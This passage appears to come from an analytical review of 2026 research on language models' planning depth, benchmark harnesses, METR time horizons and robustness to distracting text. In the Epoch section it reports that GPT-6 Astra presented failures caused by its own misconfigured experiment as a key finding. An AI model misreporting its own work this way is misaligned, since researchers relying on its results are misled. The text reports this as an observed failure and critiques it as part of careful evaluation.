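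*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* reports that an ordinary agent succeeded in 61.3% of tasks in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and that adding FLARE raised this to 77.8%. But a model that had learned by trial and error to think before acting reached 77.4% without a separate search program. The paper classifies this model as having partial lookahead, which is reasonable, but the result suggests that thinking before acting can provide much of what the paper says reasoning lacks.

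The most direct test on reasoning models suggests the opposite. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, had models play four-in-a-row on a board of four rows and nine columns. They used another model to extract every move the players considered in their reasoning, including the opponent's possible replies. The analysis covers 9,696 turns by 14 models whose full reasoning was available, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B.

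The models looked an average of 1.0 to 3.5 moves ahead, counting both players' moves. Earlier research estimated four to six moves for people, though with a different method. Models that considered more first moves won more often. Looking further ahead had no measurable effect on winning once the number of first moves was taken into account.

Chen and colleagues then tested which rule best predicted the moves that the models actually made. They scored positions with a simple formula that counts pieces in a row and pieces near the centre. A myopic rule scores only the position right after each candidate move. A full-tree rule scores the end of every sequence that the model wrote out and works backwards, assuming that each side picks its best move. They also fitted a mixture of the two:

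value of a move = (1 − γ) × score right after the move + γ × value from later positions

γ was close to zero for every fitted model. Of the two pure rules, the myopic rule alone predicted the move correctly 1,236 times, and the full-tree rule alone did so 512 times.

They also deleted parts of three models' reasoning and let each model choose again. Deleting everything about the chosen move changed the choice in 32% to 60% of turns. Restoring only the paragraphs about the move and its immediate consequences reduced this to between 2.5% and 4.5%. Restoring the deeper lookahead as well reduced it by at most another 2.1 percentage points. So the reasoning affected the choice, with hardly any of the effect coming from the deeper lookahead.

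This is fairly strong evidence that these models choose short-sightedly, but it comes from only one game and has two other weaknesses. The simple formula may misjudge later positions that the model judged more accurately, which would make the full-tree rule look worse than it should. A paragraph about the immediate move may contain a conclusion the model reached by looking further ahead, so deleting the deeper passages would not remove their influence. The analysis also had to exclude closed models such as GPT-5, because their developers publish only summaries of the models' reasoning.

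*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) also reports a "myopic horizon", but its evidence is weaker. Probes of the models' internal states detected the exact final answer only about one step before the working ended. But one of the tasks was to decide whether a count is odd or even, which is impossible to know before the last digit, so detecting the answer late in that task is little evidence about foresight.

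### Current models and the best overall choice

The newest relevant results come from *AlgoWorlds* (Xu, Wang and Meng, August 2026). In each of the benchmark's 240 problems, an agent uses tools to gather information within a budget, then submits one decision, such as which vehicle should do which job. In all ten problem types, the choices affect each other, so choosing the best option for each part separately does not generally give the best overall result. An exact algorithm computes the optimum.

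Claude Opus 4.8 submitted a decision that met all the constraints in 96% of runs, but found the optimum in only 39%. GPT-5.6 Sol met the constraints in 98% of runs and found the optimum in 38%. Missing information explains few of these failures, since GPT-5.6 Sol also missed the optimum in 58% of the runs in which it had gathered enough information to work it out. Models have recently improved quickly on long tasks, but a model can complete a task without finding the best way to do it.

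The averages hide very large differences between types of problem:

| Problem | Decision | Optimal, Claude Opus 4.8 | Optimal, GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basket Assembly | Buy tickets that cover each item exactly once | 100% | 100% |
| Fleet Dispatch | Assign jobs to vehicles | 88% | 94% |
| Authorization Planning | Put packages in a sequence | 63% | 72% |
| Migration Portfolio | Choose packages and the domains that support them | 22% | 7% |
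| Transit Routing | Choose one leg for each stage of a journey | 0% | 1% |

A simple greedy policy is unlikely to explain the Fleet Dispatch results. Each vehicle has limited capacity and a fixed cost if it is used, so giving every job to the cheapest vehicle can exceed the capacity limits or use too many vehicles. The models must usually have taken these effects into account. By contrast, most of Gemini 3 Pro's shortest Blocksworld plans came from tasks without this kind of conflict.

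Transit Routing looks more like the trap. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol chose a route with less travel time than the optimal route but much higher transfer costs, which put the total cost 63% above the optimum. It may have ignored the transfers when choosing the legs, or it may have considered them but searched too few combinations. The agents could not run code, and the exact algorithms need at least 33,000 elementary operations for the easiest problems and up to 67 million for the hardest.

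The amount of computation cannot be the whole explanation, because Basket Assembly problems fall within the same ranges. The requirement to cover each item exactly once probably rules out most combinations of tickets early on, while a journey allows many routes that differ only in total cost. Xu and colleagues suggest that running code or using a solver might improve the results. Testing this would also help identify the cause, because a model that writes a correct search program has understood how the choices interact, even if it cannot carry out the search in its own text.

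## ARC-AGI-3 and time horizons: long tasks in current models

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 puzzle games that the non-profit ARC Prize released in March 2026. Unlike in AlgoWorlds, the agent has to work out for itself what counts as a good decision. Results on ARC-AGI-3 and other tests of long tasks depend partly on persistence, which means keeping track of a task over many steps. Persistence is different from choosing a good strategy, because a model can work steadily for hours on a poor approach.

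### Games without instructions

The games are turn-based and two-dimensional, with several levels. The player knows which actions are available but not what they do or how to win. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* divides the challenge into four parts: exploring, forming a model of the rules, working out the goal and planning how to reach it. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols, so the player has to learn how the patrols behave before planning around them. A failure in any of the four parts lowers the score, so a low score does not show that a model plans badly.

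Players get credit for completing levels and for using few actions, under the rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*. The baseline for each level is h, the median number of actions among the human testers who completed it. An agent that completes the level in *a* actions, where *a* is at least h, gets

level score = (h / a)²

If the baseline is 10 actions, an agent scores 25% for taking 20 actions and 1% for taking 100. Only moves in the game count as actions, so an agent can think for any length of time between them.

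At least two people beat each game, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, but this is partly because the designers removed or revised games that were too hard. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored only 48% on the public games.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the leading models all scored below 1%. The Decoder, a technology news site, lists 0.37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.26% for GPT-5.4, 0.25% for Claude Opus 4.6 and zero for Grok 4.20. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-5.5, which scored 0.4%, could barely play the games. The low score alone doesn't establish this, because an agent that finished every level but took ten times as many actions as people would also score only 1%.

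Scores then rose quickly:

| Model | Date | Standard setup | Setup adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March 2026 | 0.37% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 79% | – |

The Claude score comes from *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026). His review of GPT-6.2 Astra, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes the scores that ARC Prize verified for that model. A score of 70.3% could mean that the model completed every level with about 19% more actions than the median person, or that it matched people on about 70% of levels and failed the rest.

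### What the adapted setup supplies

The two setups use different harnesses, meaning the software that passes the game to the model and controls what the model sees on its next turn. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the standard harness carries forward notes the model has saved. The adapted harness preserves the model's reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations. It gives the model no extra information about the games.

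OpenAI had already found in July that such settings affect scores. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, which left the model with only its past moves and some brief notes. It also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the older material raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens.

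OpenAI has an interest in a setup that favours its own models, but ARC Prize's tests of GPT-6 Astra show the same effect at every level of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

More reasoning generally helped a lot with the standard harness, probably because the model had to work out parts of the game again on each turn, but it hardly mattered with the adapted harness. The score at "none" breaks this pattern and suggests that preserved reasoning is not the whole explanation. If the model did no private reasoning at that setting, there was none to preserve, and the rise from 35.2% to 96.7% must come from the handling of the conversation history.

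Most of GPT-6 Astra's difficulty with the standard harness was therefore in retaining what it had learned, which is a matter of persistence. Memory was only part of the problem for GPT-5.6 Sol, which still scored below the average human tester with both settings on. A better harness can't explain the rise from 7.8% to 62.7% between the two models unless ARC Prize changed the standard harness in the meantime. The newer model was probably better at understanding the games, choosing what to write down, or both.

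### Playing efficiently

With the adapted harness at maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people, even after the models began to solve the games. It describes an almost all-or-nothing pattern, in which a leading model that understands how a game works generally plays it about as efficiently as people do.

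This is good evidence that the model can plan in an unfamiliar setting. One of its notes lists, in order, three adjustments to two moving parts, so it sometimes planned several moves ahead. But the human testers were members of the public, and the baseline is their median, not the shortest solution. A model could beat that baseline and still miss the best plan, as models often did in AlgoWorlds. The games also have fixed rules and goals, which makes them easier to learn by experiment than most real situations.

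Letting a model write code also changes the test. In a harness called PRO-LONG, GPT-6 Astra wrote a maze solver, a model of the moving patrols and a program that checked its predictions against what happened. A small open model that plays by writing and running Python won first place in a contest that ran until the end of June (ARC Prize, 2026). Strands Agents, which makes software for agents, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the Strands harness. The model's leaderboard score is 30.16%, but the two scores may come from different sets of games.

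These scores measure the model and its tools together. They give some support to Xu and colleagues' suggestion that running code would help agents find the best decision in AlgoWorlds, but they are weaker evidence of how well a model plans in its own text.

### Measuring a task by human time

METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. For most tasks, METR pays professionals to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. The model makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve to the results:

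probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here h is the model's 50% horizon, t is the human time for the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ again maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works, since models usually finish several times faster than people.

A task counts as long only if it can't easily be split into independent parts, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make one long task. Debugging a complex system is a typical long task, because each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

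Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The longest horizon in March 2025 was about an hour, and horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months. Most of the tasks involve software, and METR expects horizons in other fields to differ widely.

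The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the human completion times were all wrong by as much as individual people differ from each other, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

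Long tasks are especially hard to calibrate. METR's previous collection had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them (METR, 2026). Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for a model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that getting from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than getting from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

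### What a long horizon requires

A 27-hour horizon is strong evidence of persistence, because even a small error rate would compound over so much work unless the model corrected its mistakes. It is weaker evidence of good strategy, because the model needs an approach that works, but the automatic check generally doesn't measure whether a better one was available.

GPT-5, released in 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded in all six attempts on about a third, failed in all six on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had an even chance of success, all six would have the same outcome on only about 3% of the tasks. Most of the failures therefore fall on particular tasks, as they did for Claude Opus 5 on business tasks. GPT-5 may have lacked some knowledge, chosen the wrong approach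 or overlooked a requirement on those tasks.

METR's November update also includes tasks that call for judgement, on which models did less well. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff found none of the model-designed AI evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago, though that bar is presumably lower than being useful to METR's staff.

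### Real work at OpenAI and Epoch AI

Horizons on real work appear to be much shorter. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours. This suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds that time horizons at 80% success based on METR's chart are 33 times as long as those for real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. He derives the METR-style horizons from other benchmark scores instead of using measured ones, so the exact ratios are doubtful, but a large gap is plausible. METR describes its own tasks as "cleaner" than real work, which often depends on earlier conversations and has no automatic test of success. Some tasks that employees give models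 may also be impossible.

The research group Epoch AI gives models tasks from its own work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and grades the results by the standard it applies to employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met this standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

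Task selection partly explains why no model passed, as it does General365's low scores. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, an account of the October round, explain that Epoch removed a simple chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. They also warn that a score of 65% doesn't mean a model is 65% of the way to doing the job, because the requirements it met may be the easier ones.

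The kinds of mistakes the models made are more informative than the averages. In research tasks, they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. Working longer would not fix these faults if a model spent the extra time improving its first idea, as DeepSeek-R1 generally did in Blocksworld. A model that relies on its first attempt is not necessarily choosing greedily, because it may have looked many steps ahead during that attempt.

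In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A month earlier, it had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games in which a player with a wrong theory soon sees a move fail. In the experiment, GPT-6 Astra could finish without anything contradicting its explanation, so it would have had to check its own setup unprompted to find the mistake.

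## NoisyBench: irrelevant documents, old chats and near-miss text

Lee and colleagues built NoisyBench, released in January 2026, to measure how much a misleading passage lowers a model's accuracy, which General365 cannot show. They put long stretches of unhelpful text in front of questions from eleven existing datasets. Earlier researchers had done much the same with single sentences in school arithmetic problems.

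### Extra sentences in school arithmetic

GSM-IC, a 2023 dataset from Shi and colleagues, adds irrelevant sentences to word problems. Accuracy depended on how much the added sentence's wording overlapped with the problem, but hardly on the size of the number in it. Telling the models to feel free to ignore irrelevant information helped. When a model answered each problem 20 times, at least one answer was right for 99.7% of the problems, so the models could nearly always do the arithmetic, but not reliably.

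In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) added clauses to math problems that look relevant but don't change the answer. In one problem from their GSM-NoOp set, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Such clauses lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 94.9% to 63.1% and o1-preview's from 92.7% to 77.4%.

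A person could easily misread some of the clauses too. In one problem, the question is how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The donation doesn't affect the intended answer, but o1-mini and o1-preview compared the cost of only the food left after it.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, dispute another GSM-Symbolic result, that models do worse when only the names and numbers in a problem change. They found a significant change in performance in only 8 of 20 open models. They did not retest the effect of irrelevant clauses.

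*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (September 2026) revisits misleading clauses in word problems, with a control for length and digits. A filler clause without digits made no measurable difference to accuracy. When the models wrote out their working, a filler clause with the same number as the misleading one lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points, and the misleading clause lowered it by about twice as much. Roughly half of the loss from the misleading clause therefore came from the extra number, and the rest from the clause seeming relevant.

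### Four versions of each question

NoisyBench has 2,766 questions, each given clean and with random documents, other people's old chats or a hard negative in front. Most of these additions are over 12,000 tokens long. Lee and colleagues tested seven reasoning models, all from 2025. These are the scores of the strongest, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in per cent:

| Dataset | What it tests | Clean | Random documents | Old chats | Hard negatives |
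|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SealQA | Questions with conflicting search results | 65.6 | 65.1 | 64.8 | 64.0 |
| MultihopRAG | Combining facts from several documents | 84.0 | 81.0 | 82.8 | 33.0 |
| MuSiQue | Multi-step questions about documents | 87.3 | 85.0 | 84.9 | 37.4 |
| BBEH-Mini | A small version of BIG-Bench Extra Hard | 70.2 | 66.3 | 58.5 | 35.2 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
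| GPQA-Diamond | Advanced science | 84.4 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 69.8 |
| Self-awareness | Answers about being an AI | 97.9 | 85.4 | 76.3 | 92.1 |
| Survival instinct | Attitudes to being switched off | 84.4 | 79.3 | 53.7 | 82.5 |
| BBQ | Avoiding social stereotypes | 94.0 | 90.0 | 84.0 | 60.5 |
| τ-bench retail | Customer service for a shop | 74.8 | 70.4 | 40.0 | 25.2 |
| τ-bench airline | Customer service for an airline | 52.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 44.0 |
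| **Reported average** | | **77.8** | **70.8** | **62.5** | **48.0** |
| **Ordinary average** | | **80.2** | **74.2** | **67.3** | **57.0** |

The damage varies widely with the benchmark and the type of distractor. Hard negatives lowered Gemini's score by 51 points on MultihopRAG but by fewer than five on AIME. AIME has only 30 problems, so that drop is little more than one problem. The text added to AIME was also much shorter than the text added to the other benchmarks, so its result may be weak evidence about mathematics in general. On the survival questions, old chats did far more harm than hard negatives.

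The same hard negatives also affected some models much more than others. On MultihopRAG, both Gemini models, both Qwen models and a small Llama model fell to between 26% and 33%. DeepSeek-R1 fell only from 70% to 63.3%, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b from 77% to 72.4%. Either these two models are much better at this task or something in the setup differed.

Another table in the paper supports the second explanation. It gives Qwen3-30B a score of 61% on MultihopRAG with hard negatives before training to resist distraction, but the main results give 28% for what Lee and colleagues describe as the same model. The sharp drop on this dataset is one of the paper's most striking results, so the experiment should be rerun before anyone relies on it.

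### How the average exaggerates the drop

Lee and colleagues write that performance falls by up to 80%. That drop was for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they mention in the same sentence as the 80% figure, dropped by 38%.

Both figures use the harmonic mean, which for n scores is

harmonic mean = n / (1/score₁ + 1/score₂ + … + 1/scoreₙ)

The harmonic mean gives heavy weight to low scores. Scores of 90 and 10 have an ordinary average of 50 but a harmonic mean of 18. The 8-billion-parameter model's score on the retail tasks fell from 10.2% to 0.8%, and the reciprocal of 0.8% makes up over 70% of the sum in the denominator. Without the retail tasks, the model's overall score would have dropped by 51% instead of 80.6%.

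Ordinary averages give smaller drops for all seven models:

| Model | Drop with hard negatives, as reported | Drop in the ordinary average |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 30% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 34% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | 29% |
| Qwen3-30B | 41% | 36% |
| Qwen3-4B | 44% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 81% | 45% |

Every model scored lower, and these losses are still large. But the larger models lost 20% to 30% of their score, far less than 80%.

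The scores are also hard to interpret. The paper's description implies that a GPQA question counts as solved if at least one of eight tries is right. Random guessing among four options would pass that test 90% of the time, yet one of the lowest scores is 30%, for the 8-billion-parameter model on clean GPQA questions. The scores look more like accuracy on single tries.

### How the authors wrote the hard negatives

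Lee and colleagues used the hard negatives that came with the three document-search datasets. For the other datasets, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro write new ones. They instructed it to write long, plausible text that would "increase cognitive load and plausible confusion", for instance through near-miss reasoning, without changing the correct answer.

A language model then checked whether each text was consistent with the question and whether it gave away the answer. These checks removed very few samples. Their instructions describe a distractor as a wrong answer option, which should be a date if the right answer is a date. This description makes little sense for a document of several thousand words, so the checks may have missed texts that changed the problem.

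One printed example suggests that they did. The question mentions two parents, Noor and Miguel, who refused to sign a permission slip, and asks which of them strictly obeys their husband. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information. The hard negative contains stories about the two, and according to the model's working, Noor accepts her husband's view in one of them. The model picks Noor, which is wrong because one story doesn't establish strict obedience. But the text does bear on the question, so it is hard to call irrelevant.

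On BBQ, hard negatives lowered DeepSeek-R1's score from 93% to 33.7%. Lee and colleagues cite this drop, and Gemini's, as proof that random text is enough to bring out social bias. But with random documents, DeepSeek-R1 scored 87% and Gemini 90%.

The customer-service results have a different problem. In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer from a written brief that the tested agent doesn't see. The hard negative that Lee and colleagues print for a flight booking is written as part of such a brief, and adds the customer's thoughts about frequent-flyer perks and a baggage offer that may have expired. If this text went into the brief, some of the failures may have come from a confused simulated customer instead of a distracted agent.

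There is better evidence that content matters as well as length. Lee and colleagues mixed the three kinds of text while keeping total length constant. The mixtures did more harm than any single kind, and those with hard negatives did the most. In another comparison, accuracy fell as the added text became more similar to the question. However, *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) reports that related text can also steer a model towards the right answer.

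Giving the models tools such as a search engine and a calculator improved their scores on clean questions but lowered them whenever the input contained distracting text. Lee and colleagues suggest that the agents relied on whatever their tools returned and carried early mistakes into later steps. Bigger models were more robust, but in the Qwen3 family most of the improvement came by 8 billion parameters, and the versions with 14 and 32 billion did about equally well.

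### Longer working and lower accuracy

Models also wrote more when the added text was similar to the question. To see whether writing more helped, Lee and colleagues collected five answers to each question and ranked them by length. On clean questions, longer answers were more accurate on some datasets and less accurate on others. With hard negatives, longer answers were less accurate on every dataset they examined.

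Long working can be a result of distraction, so a link between longer answers and more errors doesn't show that thinking longer makes distraction worse. Comparing answers to the same question rules out the explanation that harder questions simply produce longer answers, but it doesn't rule out differences between attempts. Suppose a model finds the right fact at once on one attempt and answers correctly after 800 tokens. On another attempt it picks up a wrong fact from the distractor, runs into a contradiction, tries to repair it and gives a wrong answer after 4,000 tokens. In this case the distraction caused the long working, and cutting it short would only produce the wrong answer sooner.

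Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, came closer to separating cause from effect by also setting the amount of thinking themselves. Their questions are trivial. A typical prompt says that you have an apple and an orange, adds one to five irrelevant statements about probabilities and then asks how many fruits you have. The answer is always 2. In one setup the model chose how long to think, and in the other the prompt requested a budget, starting from no thinking at all. Accuracy changed as follows from the shortest working to the longest:

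| Model | Model chooses the length | Prompt requests the length |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | From nearly 100% to about 85–90% | Similar fall |
| DeepSeek-R1 | From 70% to 30% with five distractors | No such fall |
| OpenAI o3 | Slight fall | Mostly stable |

Asking Claude Opus 4 to think more lowered its accuracy, which is fairly good evidence of a causal effect. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell sharply only when the model chose how long to think, so most of that drop probably reflects attempts that had already gone wrong. R1 is therefore probably not the clearest case of harmful overthinking, even though the left-hand column alone suggests it is.

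The requested budgets controlled output length only loosely, though models did write more when asked for more. The prompts also used words such as "think harder" and "ultrathink", which may change how a model reads an easy question by suggesting that it is a trick.

Gema and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found one way that longer thinking can hurt. The models first got distracted by the irrelevant details, then considered the simple answer, then returned to the details and answered wrongly. They seemed to be trying to use everything in the prompt, which is sensible in an exam, where most of the numbers matter. This explanation also fits the kiwi problem.

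The effect depends heavily on the task. Accuracy stayed high on GSM-IC and ordinary school arithmetic as the reasoning grew longer. When the irrelevant material was Python code, o3 improved as the requested reasoning budget rose, while Claude Opus 4 fell to about 80%. In a version that disguised trivial questions as famous paradoxes, extra distractors made o3 more accurate. In one of these questions, the model reads the odds that two people "in a room" share a birthday and must then say how many rooms there are. Gema and colleagues think the extra text made the paradox harder to recognise, so the model was less likely to attempt the famous solution.

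### Distractors in pictures

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, tested newer models on questions about images. They added a true but irrelevant detail to each picture, such as an extra label on a chart, without hiding anything the model needed. Human experts checked every picture, and the final set has 506, down from 800. Some of the rejected pictures were probably just badly drawn, but the filter is still much stricter than NoisyBench's.

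The losses were also much smaller. GPT-5 fell from 81.6% to 78.1%, and the older GPT-4o fell from 76.7% to 69.2%. Pictures and long documents are too different for a direct comparison, but GPT-5's 3.5-point loss suggests that a strong model can ignore most clearly irrelevant details.

Sun and colleagues also compared reasoning models with the models they were built from. Qwen2.5-VL lost 6.3 points to distraction, while five reasoning versions of it lost between 8.1 and 12.8. Qwen3-VL lost 1.2 points and its reasoning version lost 4.0, a difference of about 14 pictures. On blurred or otherwise degraded images, the reasoning versions held up about as well as the originals, so their added weakness seems specific to distraction. However, they differ from the originals in training as well as in how long they think.

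GPT-5 dates from 2025, so even these results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. Those models are far better at long tasks, which constantly require them to sort useful material from useless material, so they have very likely become better at handling distractions too. Measuring the improvement would require a new paired test.

### Rewarding the model for finding the right passage

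As a remedy, Lee and colleagues propose a "rationale-aware reward" for identifying the helpful information, in addition to rewarding correct final answers. A model rewarded only for correct final answers can reach them from memory or by luck, and it can fail through ignorance as well as distraction. During training, the model has to copy or paraphrase the helpful information into a marked part of its output. Another language model compares this with a reference passage and gives a reward if they match.

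They compared this with three alternatives. One was a prompt designed to help the model search a long context, and another was supervised training on worked examples that included distractors. The third was reinforcement learning with a reward for the final answer only. The table shows harmonic means over the eleven datasets:

| Model | Added text | Untrained | Prompt | Supervised | Answer reward | Answer and passage reward |
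|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Random documents | 35.7 | 34.8 | 21.2 | 38.1 | 44.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | Hard negatives | 24.6 | 25.0 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Random documents | 11.6 | 12.0 | 8.9 | 19.5 | 23.9 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Hard negatives | 6.3 | 14.4 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | Random documents | 45.5 | 45.6 | 32.1 | 46.2 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | Hard negatives | 41.6 | 42.2 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

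The 44.6 in the first row corrects the 55.5 that Lee and colleagues report. The eleven scores behind that figure have a harmonic mean of 44.6 and an ordinary average of 51.0. The correction reduces the gain over the untrained model from 55% to 25%. Most of that row's advantage over the answer reward comes from one dataset, BBEH-Mini, where the score rises from 15.9% to 33.4%. Without that increase, the harmonic mean would be about 39.

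The passage reward gives the highest score in every row, but with hard negatives it beats the answer reward by only about two points, and the paper gives no margins of error. The trained models also improved on clean questions, so part of the gain may come from better problem-solving in general. The gap between clean and noisy scores would have to shrink to show that the models resist distraction better.

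A bigger worry is that the untrained Qwen3-4B scores much lower here than in the main results. On AIME, it starts at 18.7% here but scores 60% there. Its average with random documents in the main results is 45.2, slightly higher than the 44.6 it reaches here after training. If the main results are right, the best training method only returned the model to about its original score. A tighter limit on output length might explain the difference, but the paper doesn't say.

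Supervised training lowered the average in five of the six rows. Lee and colleagues attribute this to forgetting, in which training on new examples damages skills the model already had. But Yang and colleagues found that training on arithmetic problems with strong distractors made models more robust, even on problems unlike those in training, so the failure may be due to the particular examples or training settings. They improved results on unfamiliar problems further by having a second model score each reasoning step while the first searched through possible steps. This gives some independent support for judging more than the final answer.

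## The car wash question: a salient cue against an unstated requirement

Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 100 metres away. Should they walk or drive? They should drive, because the car has to be there. A version of this question with a distance of 50 metres spread on social media in February 2026. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all four chatbots in the original post recommended walking, and that only five of 53 models answered correctly across repeated trials in a follow-up test.

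Unlike the stray documents in NoisyBench, the short distance is a good reason to walk for most errands. To answer correctly, a model has to recognize that the car must be at the car wash, which the question doesn't state, and give that requirement more weight than the distance. A wrong answer could therefore come from poor planning, if the model never checks what washing a car requires, or from distraction, if the short distance leads it to choose walking before it checks.

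### How distance moves the answer

Li and colleagues measured the preferences of seven open models directly from their token probabilities. After each question they added the word "Final:" and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers:

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score s means that "walk" is the more likely of the two words. Counting only those words, the chance of "walk" is 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). Qwen3.5-27B averaged +2.2 on the car wash question, which is a 90% chance of "walk", and gpt-oss-120b averaged −2.4, or about 8%.

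The study used three errands, each phrased six ways: the car wash, a petrol station 50 metres away and a tyre shop 80 metres away. Six of the seven models preferred walking in every phrasing of the car wash question, and they got 9 of their 108 prompts right across the three errands. The seventh, gpt-oss-120b, preferred driving on 16 of its 18 prompts.

The tyre shop is a poor choice of errand because the car has a flat tyre, and the paper elsewhere uses driving on a flat tyre as an example of an action whose precondition fails. Excluding the tyre shop doesn't improve the models' results, though, because it accounts for six of their nine correct answers. On the other errands, they got only 3 of 72 prompts right.

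Li and colleagues then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. As a control, they asked about going out for coffee, where distance is a sensible basis for the decision. A model that treated the car's presence as an absolute requirement would prefer driving to the car wash at every distance. Only gpt-oss-120b did:

| Model | Score for coffee at 10 m | Score for car wash at 10 m | Starts to prefer driving for coffee | Starts to prefer driving to car wash |
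|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | 3 km | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | 3 km | 1 km |
| gpt-oss-20b | +4.6 | +2.7 | Never | 3 km |
| gpt-oss-120b | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

For every model, the car wash score falls with distance in much the same way as the coffee score, but it starts lower. At 10 metres, Qwen3.5-27B has a 99.8% chance of answering "walk" for coffee and a 92% chance for the car wash. The purpose of the trip affects its answer, but far too little, since washing the car requires driving it there.

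The curve for gpt-oss-120b has the same shape. This model answers the car wash question correctly largely because its tendency to answer "walk" is weak in general. Even for coffee 10 metres away, its chance of answering "walk" is only 71%, so a small shift is enough to change its answer to "drive".

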